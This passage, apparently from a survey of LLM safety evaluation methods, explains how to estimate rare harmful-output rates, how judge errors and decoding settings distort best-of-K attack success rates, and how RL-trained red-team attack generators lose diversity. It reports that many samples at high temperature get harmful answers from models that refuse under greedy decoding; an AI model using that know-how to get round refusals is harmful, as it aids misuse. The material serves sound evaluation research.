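Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how common such small probabilities are. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark, and added no wording designed to get round refusals. Five open models answered each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. A small language model fine-tuned as a judge scored every response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful response:

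| Model | Greedy decoding | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More samples also changed the ranking. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples per request, and less safe after that.

The last column counts the requests for which at least one of the 10,000 responses was harmful. It doesn't measure how often the models give harmful answers, because a request with one harmful response counts the same as a request with 5,000. A request with a true harm rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted.

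### How judge errors accumulate

A judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless response in 10,000 would produce the same 63%, even for a model that never gave a harmful answer, because $1 - 0.9999^{10000} = 0.63$. The figure for Qwen2.5-7B is almost exactly that. Ordinary validation can't rule out such a small error rate, because showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 harmless responses with no false flags.

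Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, but they report neither a false-positive rate nor a human check of the flagged responses. However, the judge flagged only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, so its false-positive rate could be at most about 2 in 100,000 if it were the same for every harmless response. Even at that rate, false flags could explain only a small part of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

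Real judges are less consistent across models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four other judges on flagged responses, half of which human raters considered harmful. One judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. False flags could therefore be more common for one model than for another, which could change how the models rank.

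The same study collected human labels for 6,642 responses that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had scored above 0.5. By its counts, people rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so nearly four in five flags were wrong. The paper's percentages contradict these counts, listing 78% as harmful. The counts are more plausible because the paper also reports that ratings became rarer toward the harmful end of the scale. Many of the responses came from attacks, so the share of false flags may differ for plain requests.

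*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports a smaller check of the same judge, in which two people graded 400 flagged responses. They agreed with 59% of the flags on greedy responses. When the judge had flagged only one of many samples, they agreed 54% of the time, so a single flag was weak evidence of harm.

Neither figure can serve as a general correction, because the share of correct flags depends on how common harmful responses are. If a judge catches every harmful response and wrongly flags 1 harmless response in 10,000, then 99% of its flags are correct when 1 response in 100 is harmful. Half are correct when 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and only 1% are correct when 1 in a million is.

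A crude judge can distort the estimated rate of harmful answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each, at temperature 0.8. Keyword matching, which counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 100%. A language-model judge that also checked for specific and convincing content gave 50%. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request. In the main benchmark, neither method had counted any of these requests as a success for this model.

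A practical way to correct for false positives is to have people read the flagged responses. Angell and colleagues' experiment produced 3.13 million responses per model, so a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would add about 313 false flags per model, few enough to read. Reading the flagged responses to each request until one proves harmful is enough to correct the share of requests with at least one harmful response. Correcting the harm rate itself also requires reading a random sample of the remaining flagged responses.

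*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If 54% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, three flags include at least one harmful response 90% of the time. But the errors are probably not independent for a collapsed model, because its responses tend to be alike and a judge that misclassifies one will probably misclassify others like it.

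Harmful responses that go unflagged are harder to find. If people read 1,000 unflagged responses and find nothing harmful, up to 0.3% of unflagged responses could still be harmful, which is 30 times the rate in the opening example. A rate based on confirmed flags is therefore best treated as a lower estimate.

### What a clean test rules out

When $n$ independent samples contain no harmful answer, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is the rate at which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

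$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For large $n$ this is close to $3/n$, the limit used earlier for attempts that all fail.

| Clean samples | Upper limit on harm rate | Harms per million uses at that limit | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 2,990 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 300 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 30 | 0.005% |

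A test with 1,000 samples will usually find no harmful answers from a model that would give about 100 in a million uses. The test's upper limit of 0.3% is still correct, because the true rate of about 0.01% is well below it.

The upper limit on the rate of harmful answers applies only to what the evaluator sampled. If the evaluator sampled a thousand responses to one request, the limit applies to that request alone. Sampling one response to each of a thousand requests gives a limit on the average rate across requests of the same kind, some of which may produce harmful answers far more often than the average.

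Published results don't always show how often a model gives a harmful response. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, sampling five responses to each at temperature 1. For four prompts, the model gave at least one response that the evaluation scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the card doesn't give the number of the 1,640 responses that were scored this way, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which matters more to users.

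The limit also applies only to the decoding settings used in the test. Truncation can remove harmful answers, just as it removed the right answer in the three-answer example, so a model that gives no harmful answers in a test with truncation may still give them to users who sample without it.

### How much a clean result should change the odds

An upper limit doesn't show how strongly a clean result favours one view of the model over another. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of a clean result if the model has an elevated harm rate $p_1$ divided by its probability if the rate is an acceptable $p_0$:

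$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the prior odds of an elevated rate by $\Lambda$ gives the odds after the test, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Kaur's main example compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% using 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark. If none of the answers is harmful, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.77, or 0.375 bits of evidence for the lower rate. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should then lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44%. A single harmful answer would instead raise it to 61%.

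For more common harms, the same clean result is strong evidence. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, it lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. Kaur therefore argues that safety benchmarks have some value, and that evaluators should work out in advance which claims a benchmark could support.

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift in the odds that a single result can produce within a fixed testing budget. For a benchmark with a limited number of prompts, the strongest possible evidence of safety is a result with no harmful answers. If the acceptable rate of harmful answers is half the elevated rate, cutting the odds of the elevated rate to a tenth of their previous value takes 458 prompts with no harmful answers for an elevated rate of 1%, 4,602 for 0.1%, and 46,049 for 0.01%.

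These numbers depend on the two rates the evaluator chooses to compare. If they compare a 0.1% rate with a rate of zero, 520 prompts with no harmful answers give a ratio of 0.59 instead of 0.77.

They also assume that the prompts are roughly independent. Many benchmarks contain groups of prompts built from the same template, and a model that refuses one is likely to refuse the rest. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the group size and $\rho$ is the correlation within groups. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones, and the ratio in the main example rises to about 0.87. Kaur notes that this is only an approximation, but correlation always makes a clean result more likely at a given harm rate.

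A more sensitive test can help more than a larger one. Kaur gives the hypothetical case of a red-teaming campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11, which is stronger evidence that the model is acceptable than 4,000 clean prompts provide in the main example. A method that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence either way. To estimate how often a method succeeds against unsafe models, evaluators need to try it on a model they know is unsafe.

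### Sampling from a model that refuses less

Importance sampling can estimate a rare harm rate with far fewer samples. The evaluator draws responses from a second model, called the proposal, that gives harmful answers more often than the target. The estimate then weights each harmful response by how much less likely it was under the target:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

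Here $P(x_i)$ and $Q(x_i)$ are the probabilities of response $x_i$ under the target and the proposal, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased because the proposal produces each response with probability $Q(x)$, which cancels the $Q(x)$ in the weight. This works only if the proposal can produce every harmful response that the target can, so truncating the proposal's output could make the estimate too low.

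In the opening example, the target gives a harmful answer with probability 0.0001. Suppose the proposal gives one with probability 0.4 and keeps the different harmful answers in the same proportions as the target. Every harmful response then has a weight of $0.0001/0.4 = 0.00025$. About 200 of 500 sampled responses will be harmful, so the estimate is $200 \times 0.00025 / 500 = 0.0001$, with a standard error of about 5% of its value. Ordinary sampling would need more than 3 million responses for the same precision.

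Real proposals don't match the target this well. Angell and colleagues made theirs by altering the target's internal activity so that it refused less often, then blending the result with the original model. Blending kept the proposal similar to the target and ensured that it could produce any output the target could. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the blend that should give the least noisy estimates.

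With 1,000 samples per request, the method's estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in response to harmless questions, and helped most when the behaviour was rare.

Results for the rarest harms are harder to check. The comparison left out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples. Even when the measured rate is 1 in 1,000, the 95% interval from 10,000 samples is about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. The paper estimates a rate of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, which is too low for anyone to confirm by ordinary sampling.

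Judge errors can also distort the estimate more here. In the example, the proposal refuses less often than the target, so a refusal has a weight of $0.9999/0.6 = 1.67$. If the judge wrongly flags a single refusal among the 500 samples, it adds 0.0033 to the estimate, 33 times the true rate. Anyone checking the judge's labels should start with the flagged responses that have the largest weights.

### Why narrow distributions make the weights unstable

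Importance sampling becomes unreliable when the proposal rarely produces the harmful answers that the target is most likely to give. Suppose there are 1,000 possible harmful answers and the proposal gives each a probability of 0.0004. If the target spreads its total probability of 0.0001 evenly among them, the answers all have equal weights and the estimate is as precise as before.

Suppose the target has collapsed onto one of these answers, which has probability 0.00009, while the other 999 share the remaining 0.00001. The target's harm rate is still 0.0001, but the dominant answer now has a weight of 0.225 and each of the others has a weight of about 0.000025.

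| Result of 500 samples | Chance | Estimate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite answer missing | 82% | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Favourite answer appears once | 16% | 0.00046 | 0.0001 |

The estimate is still right on average, but its standard error is now twice the true rate. The evaluator also can't detect the problem from most runs. When the sample misses the model's most likely harmful answer, the evaluator sees about 200 harmful responses with equal weights and calculates a standard error of about 5%, although the estimate is ten times too low.

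A narrow proposal causes the same problem if it concentrates on different harmful answers than the target does. Long responses make the problem worse because a response's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 100 tokens gives a weight of about 131.

One common check is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, where the sums run over the weights of the harmful responses. It is the number of equally weighted responses that would be about as informative. A low value is a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable, but the value can be high even when the estimate is poor. For example, it would be about 200 in the runs that missed the favourite answer.

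Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per run. They averaged five runs and took reference rates from 10,000 ordinary samples:

| Type of request | Reference rate | Importance sampling | Effective sample size | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 5.9 | 2.23% |
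| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 4.7 | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 1.0 | 0.31% |

The importance sampling estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. The method would probably do better with a proposal that produced harmful answers more often, since this one produced them about as rarely as the target did (2.3% of the time for disinformation, for example). The test does show that an evaluator who uses an unsuitable proposal risks large errors. For disinformation, averaging five ordinary runs of the same size would have given a standard error of only about 9%.

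The last column gives results for Liu and colleagues' alternative, which draws every token from the target. It starts many responses with equal weights and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the unfinished responses by signs that they may become harmful, using the model's internal activity early on and the judge's score later. Each group gets about the same number of continuations, so a small group of suspicious responses is copied several times while a large group of ordinary ones shrinks. Copies share their group's total weight, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The estimated harm rate is the sum of the harmful responses' final weights.

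The gains depend heavily on the grouping. In a test on a very small story-writing model, where 1 story in 80,000 was toxic, one of the better versions needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone needed more than twice as many.

The weighted ensemble has an advantage over importance sampling if the definition of harm later broadens. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old samples, the error of importance sampling rose from 3% to 58%, because its proposal had focused on the most toxic stories. Versions of the weighted ensemble that used internal activity stayed within about 2% at the lowest threshold.

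Both methods need access to the model's internals, so outside evaluators of commercial systems usually can't use them. Evaluators who can should first compare the estimates with those from ordinary sampling, on requests where harmful answers are common enough to count. Repeating the estimate with a different proposal also helps, since it may find harmful answers that the first one missed.

### Forecasting the risk of untested requests

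Even an exact harm rate for one request may not apply to a slightly different wording. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, and the estimated harm rates often differed by several orders of magnitude. They checked 100 of the requests by drawing 100 samples per wording from Llama-3.1-8B, and found at least one harmful answer for 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the riskiest rewordings of each request.

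A few requests can account for most of the risk. Suppose 999 requests each get a harmful answer 1 time in a million, and one request gets a harmful answer 1 time in 10. If users send all 1,000 equally often, that one request accounts for 99% of the expected harm. A test on 100 of these requests, chosen at random, would leave it out 90% of the time.

If $F(\tau)$ is the share of requests with a harm rate of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $N$ new requests exceeds $\tau$ is

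$$1 - F(\tau)^N$$

Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of the rewordings and predicted this chance accurately for the other 70%. That was a fairly easy test, because a random split leaves rewordings of almost every request on both sides. Also, if no tested request exceeds $\tau$, the measured $F(\tau)$ is 1, so the predicted chance is zero for any number of new requests, even if some of them would exceed $\tau$.

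Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, offers a way past that limit. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to predict the highest risk among many requests from the highest risks in a small test. Let $R(N)$ be the harm rate that only one request in $N$ exceeds. Their method assumes that for large $N$,

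$$-\ln R(N) = C N^{-\gamma}$$

where the constants $C$ and $\gamma$ come from the ten riskiest requests in the test. On suitable logarithmic scales this is a straight line, which can be extended to larger $N$.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a harm rate $R$ of 1 in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a rate of 1 in 10,000. The values of $-\ln R$ are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in requests multiplies this quantity by about two thirds. If the pattern continues, it falls to 6.1 for 10,000 requests and 4.1 for 100,000, which correspond to harm rates of 0.2% and 1.7%. A developer could therefore foresee harmful answers at a larger scale even if 1,000 test requests looked nearly safe.

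Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the transformed risks of all the requests.

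Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence for each substance. This requires no sampling or judge, but it leaves out every other wording of the same information. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with repeated sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting responses that contained a key term. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts were correct about whether the highest risk would exceed 50%.

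Forecasting from samples is harder when the model nearly always refuses. With 100 samples per request, the smallest measurable nonzero rate is 1%, and fewer than ten requests may produce any harmful answer, which is too few to fit the line. Jones and colleagues used 500 samples per request in such cases and suggested importance sampling as an alternative that takes less compute.

The method also assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues never extended a forecast by more than a factor of 1,000, and they did not test the method on people who change their requests when refused. If users start asking about something the test set left out, the ten riskiest test requests provide no basis for a forecast.

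## Comparing attack success rates across decoding settings

A harm rate describes one request, but published red-team results usually combine many requests into a single attack success rate. That rate depends on the number of attempts per request and the decoding settings, so two studies of the same model can report very different rates even when their findings are consistent.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the term "attack success rate" is misleading, because the rate is the share of goals met, not the share of attacks that succeed. A goal is usually one harmful request. An evaluator can raise a best-of-K rate just by increasing K.

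### A best-of-392 rate against a one-shot rate

Their main example is a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang and colleagues' own method, which changed only the decoding settings, had a success rate of 0.89, while a rival method, GCG, had a success rate of 0.31. The first method drew 8 responses to each request under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked one of these responses, and the judge decided whether it was harmful. GCG got a single response per request, under one fixed setting.

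The 0.89 is essentially a best-of-392 rate and the 0.31 is a one-shot rate. With 392 attempts, a request that succeeds only 1% of the time will succeed at least once with probability 0.98. The gap therefore doesn't show which method works better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts as well, using prompts it had already generated for each request. At one attempt each, the ranking might even reverse, because they later measured a one-shot rate of only about 0.2 for plain sampling from the same model. (The 0.2 and the 0.31 come from separate experiments, so this is only a hint.)

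### Why temperature affects the two rates differently

To separate the effect of the settings from that of the number of attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of the same 49 settings, for a total of 240,100 responses per model. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0 because the original study had stopped at 1.0.

For Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose with temperature and when top-k or top-p kept more tokens. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from a success rate of practically zero to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-shot average but not in the best-of-49 rate.

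Two hypothetical requests show why:

| One-shot rate | Best-of-49 rate | Best-of-392 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 → 0.6 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| 0.001 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.39 | 0.32 → 0.98 |

In the average success rate for single attempts, one request whose rate falls from 0.9 to 0.6 offsets about 33 requests whose rates rise from 0.001 to 0.01. With 49 attempts per request, the first request is still almost certain to succeed at least once, and the expected number of the other 33 that succeed at least once rises by about 11.

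Llama 2 7B Chat was an exception, because its rate of harmful answers on a single attempt rose more clearly with temperature. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that raising the success rate takes both a high-entropy setting and many attempts. That fits the 13-billion-parameter model well but is too strong as a general rule.

An unequal number of attempts can also make an attack look more useful than it is. Chu and colleagues tested 17 attack methods with about 50 attempts per request but gave the unmodified requests only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unmodified requests had a success rate of 0.31, while the best attack reached 0.88 and most of the others scored below 0.6. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 attempts at temperature 2.0, the success rate was 0.83.

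The 0.83 and 0.88 are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different judges. Some requests also weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. If a model usually declines a request like that but occasionally answers it, the best-of-50 rate goes up even though the answer is harmless.

Extra attempts also matter at ordinary temperatures. Nguyen and colleagues read the responses from the Llama 2 7B test described earlier, which used 100 attempts per request at temperature 0.8, and found at least one success for about 42% of the requests.

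### Refusals in one sample and in ten

Work on refusals shows the same difference between rates in newer models. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models 2,650 prompts from three safety benchmarks. A model should refuse about half of these prompts and answer the rest. For each model, they kept the prompts it refused under greedy decoding and drew ten samples per prompt at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Three judge models voted on whether each response was a refusal, and a separate filter caught incoherent text.

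The table shows five of the models. The middle column gives each model's average benchmark result, weighted by the number of prompts the model refused in each benchmark.

| Model | Samples that still refused, T = 1 → T = 2 | Prompts with a coherent non-refusal in ten samples, T = 1 → T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% → 92.2% | 3.2% → 15.6% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 97.1% → 93.7% | 10.5% → 20.3% |
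| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.4% → 93.1% | 10.9% → 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95.0% → 85.0% | 14.2% → 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5% → 90.9% | 17.2% → 25.1% |

In the last column, up to 28% of prompts that looked safe under greedy decoding produced a non-refusal within ten tries, and the highest figure among all seven models was 38%. The middle column alone could give the impression that refusals mostly survive a high temperature.

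Neither column determines the other. At temperature 1, 5.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's samples were not refusals. If every prompt had that rate, ten samples would include a non-refusal for about 43% of prompts. The measured figure was 17%, so most non-refusals must have come from a small group of prompts.

These figures don't measure harm, because a non-refusal may contain nothing dangerous and some of the prompts were harmless ones that the models should have answered. The table also includes only prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, so a higher temperature can only lower the refusal rate. It leaves out prompts that the model answered under greedy decoding but refused at a higher temperature. Chouldechova and colleagues kept all their requests in the average, which helps explain why their one-shot rate barely moved.

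Truncation makes the models harder to compare because Howard and colleagues used six models' default or recommended settings, which differ. With Llama-3.1-8B's default of top-p 0.9, 70.5% of responses were incoherent at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at 2.0, so they switched to another truncation rule for that model. Under the default rule, the evaluator would have seen hardly any coherent non-refusals at temperature 2.0 because the responses were incoherent, not because the model was refusing.

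Howard and colleagues also propose a remedy in which the software starts a greedy response, returns it if it is a refusal, and otherwise discards it and samples at the chosen temperature. At temperature 2.0, this cut the share of prompts that got at least one non-refusal in ten samples to between 1.5% and 11.9%, depending on the model. If a provider adds a step like this, an evaluator who tests only the underlying model will overestimate how often repeated attempts get a non-refusal from the service.

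### When temperature seems to make little difference

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, conclude that studies don't need to report the target model's temperature, which seems to contradict these results. They tested four attack methods on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When they kept the attack prompts fixed and raised the target model's temperature from 0 to 1, the success rate changed by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction.

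Their success rate differs from the others in this section because it counts an attack prompt as successful only if the judge returns a harmful verdict on all k attempts. This is much stricter than best-of-K, which requires only one success. For a prompt that succeeds on 30% of attempts, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 97% of the time, while all ten succeed about 6 times in a million.

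The k verdicts also seem to concern one response, not k fresh ones. With the judge's temperature at 0, requiring ten harmful verdicts gave exactly the same success rate as requiring one. Fresh responses from the target model would almost certainly have differed enough to lower the rate. If the judge did score a single response repeatedly, the experiment measured a one-shot success rate, and a small effect of temperature is to be expected from Chouldechova and colleagues' results. The experiment provides little evidence about best-of-K rates, so the advice not to report temperature doesn't extend to them.

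The experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate effect. The main text mentions 10 prompts, but an appendix gives 1,000. With 10 prompts and five runs of each, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two temperatures could be about 20 percentage points.

The judge's temperature had a larger effect. Raising it from 0 to 1 lowered one attack's success rate from 86% to 32% when success required all ten verdicts to be harmful. Running the judge at temperature 0 avoids most of this variation, but its verdicts can still be wrong.

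A benchmark that takes one response per request can't settle the question either. For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) sent 440 unsafe requests to 56 models, mostly at temperature 0.7 with top-p switched off, and collected one response to each. GPT-4o complied with 30% of the requests. If that is its one-shot rate, its best-of-10 rate at the same settings could be from 30% to 97%, depending on how much its chance of complying varies between requests. Xie and colleagues warn that a fixed temperature may not fully capture how safe a model is.

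### Deciding on the threat

Before testing, an evaluator should decide whose behaviour the success rate is supposed to represent. That determines both the number of attempts and the range of settings:

| Type of access | Attempts | Decoding settings |
|---|---|---|
| Chat application | As many as a person would make by hand | Fixed by the provider |
| API | Thousands, within the provider's limits | Any the provider allows |
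| Downloaded weights | Limited only by computing power | Any |

The evaluator should then run the test twice, once at the settings ordinary users get and once at the most permissive settings available to the person in question.

The most permissive setting is the one with the highest success rate for the chosen K, which may not be the one with the highest temperature. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, produces incoherent text at temperature 2.0, which is too high to be useful here. The evaluator can find the most permissive setting by running the temperature search described earlier on a separate set of harmful requests and scoring each setting by its best-of-K rate.

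A determined user could also spread attempts over several settings, as Huang and colleagues' method did. The evaluator can estimate the success rate of such a mixture with the formula given earlier for mixed temperatures. Choosing the best setting separately for each request is riskier, because with many settings one of them will look good by chance. An evaluator who does this should use half of the samples to choose the setting and the other half to measure its success rate.

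Greedy decoding also needs repeated samples because its responses can vary between runs, although in theory they should be identical. Chouldechova and colleagues saw small differences, possibly because of reduced numerical precision and the way the software split the model across several processors. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models ten times each at temperature 0. Responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of these differences won't turn a refusal into a harmful answer, but a single run can't rule that out.

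### Storing the samples and reporting the curve

The evaluator should save every response with the exact prompt, model version, decoding settings and verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the saved data from earlier work weren't detailed enough to recalculate the rates. With a complete record, anyone can calculate the one-shot rate, the best-of-K rate for any K up to the number of samples, or the rate under a different judge.

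The record should include the formatting that marks where the user's message begins and ends. Xie and colleagues found that omitting it raised compliance by 7 to 30 percentage points in Llama 2 and Gemma models but made little difference in Llama 3. An evaluator who didn't notice the omission could easily attribute the higher compliance to temperature.

The pass@k estimator gives the best-of-K rate if harmful responses count as successes. The same advice on sample size applies, so 49 samples per request are better for estimating a best-of-20 rate than a best-of-49 rate.

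The report should then show the success rate at several values of K for each setting. Suppose a model has a success rate of 0.5 on a tenth of the requests and 0.0001 on the rest at its ordinary settings. At the permissive settings, the rates are 0.3 and 0.005. The results would be:

| Settings | One-shot | Best-of-10 | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: T = 0.7, top-p 0.95 | 0.050 | 0.101 | 0.109 |
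| Permissive: T = 1.3, no truncation | 0.035 | 0.141 | 0.455 |

With one attempt, the attack success rate is slightly lower under the permissive settings than under the restrictive ones, but with 100 attempts it is four times as high. Reporting either column alone would hide this. A table of real results would also need confidence intervals.

Describing each rate in words is safer than relying on its name. In different studies, "Top-1", for example, can mean the share of requests for which at least one of many attempts succeeded, or the success rate of the single attack prompt that worked on the most requests. These are different quantities, even if both studies used the same model and judge.

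A comparison between two models should use the same requests, the same K, and settings that match the same kind of user. To compare attacks, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend also running the unmodified requests as a baseline, with the same number of attempts and a high-entropy setting. If an attack can't beat this baseline, its success may come from repetition. They also warn against ranking types of harm by their success rates, because the requests in one category may be milder than those in another.

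Developers' reports can leave out information needed for such comparisons. The Claude 2 model card described earlier gives, in effect, a best-of-5 rate of 1.2%. The one-shot rate could be as low as 0.24%, if each counted prompt had only one bad response, or as high as 1.2%, if all five were bad. Publishing the number of bad responses for each prompt would have let readers calculate the one-shot rate and every best-of-K rate up to five.

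## Checking whether the attacks cover enough ground

An attack success rate depends on which attacks the evaluator runs. In automated red teaming, an attack generator usually writes these attacks. Developers often train the generator with reinforcement learning, so it can collapse just like the models it tests. A thousand attacks may then all be versions of one idea. If the target model resists that idea, it passes the whole test, even if a different approach would work every time. Such a test has low coverage, meaning it reaches only a small share of the ways the target can fail.

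### Why a reward for success narrows the attacks

In the simplest setup, the generator receives a reward of 1 when an attack produces a harmful response and 0 otherwise. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why this leads the generator to produce near-copies of the same attacks. Training keeps reinforcing the first few attacks that work, and a new successful attack earns no more reward than a repeated one.

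Attacks also differ in how reliably they work. Suppose a generator starts with 20 equally likely strategies, one of which succeeds 62% of the time and the others 52%. Using only the best one gives the highest average reward. A KL penalty reduces this concentration on one strategy but doesn't prevent it. With $\beta = 0.02$, the closed form given earlier makes the best strategy $e^{0.10/0.02}$, or about 148, times as likely as each of the others. Its share of attacks rises from 5% to 89%, and the effective number of strategies falls from 20 to 2. The average success rate rises by only 8 percentage points.

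Someone who wants to misuse the target needs only one attack that works, so a narrow generator imitates that person well. It is much less useful to a developer who wants to find and fix every weakness.

### Diversity over 24 rounds of training

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter attack generator, rewarding it only for successful attacks. The target model was also trained to refuse attacks that had worked. To measure diversity, Tava used a separate model to turn each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The diversity retained is the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request, divided by the same average before training. After 24 updates, three runs had retained 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of their diversity, and their attacks succeeded far more often.

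A follow-up, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared three conditions. In each of 24 iterations, the generator wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 harmful requests and then updated once. The table gives results on 26 other requests, with eight attacks each, always against the original target:

| Condition | Diversity retained, iteration 12 | Diversity retained, iteration 24 | Successful attacks, iteration 12 → 24 |
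|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% → 67% |
| Target trained alongside | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% → 84% |
| Target trained alongside, generator at half the learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% → 53% |

The generator narrowed sooner with a fixed target, but the first two conditions had nearly converged by iteration 24. Training the target alongside the generator therefore seems to delay the narrowing without preventing it. Attacks that resembled earlier successes kept about the same advantage after the target's updates, which suggests that the delay doesn't come from the target learning to refuse the generator's favourite attacks.

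Each condition had only one random seed, so the size of the delay is uncertain. The first two conditions were identical until the target's first update, but their diversity already differed by 0.16 by then. In the three earlier runs that also trained the target, diversity at iteration 12 was 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70. The 0.891 was therefore unusually high, and the typical gap from a fixed target is probably between 0.2 and 0.3 rather than 0.4.

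The records fit the explanation based on reward. In all 72 updates from the earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks. In the new runs, an attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its nearest neighbour from the previous iteration had succeeded. But Tava didn't test other rewards or measure whether an update made particular attacks more likely, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

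An evaluator could easily miss the narrowing. By iteration 24, the best-of-8 rate was 100% in all three conditions, meaning that at least one of eight attempts succeeded for every request. A measure based on shared three-word sequences hardly changed, even though more than 80% of training attacks in the first two conditions began with the same four words. In one of the earlier runs, broad strategy labels became more evenly distributed while attacks with the same label grew more alike.

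Embedding distance can change with the length of the attacks. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, diversity at iteration 24 was 0.57, 0.68 and 0.84 in the order of the table. The generators had still narrowed, but by less than when attacks of all lengths were compared.

### More randomness without new strategies

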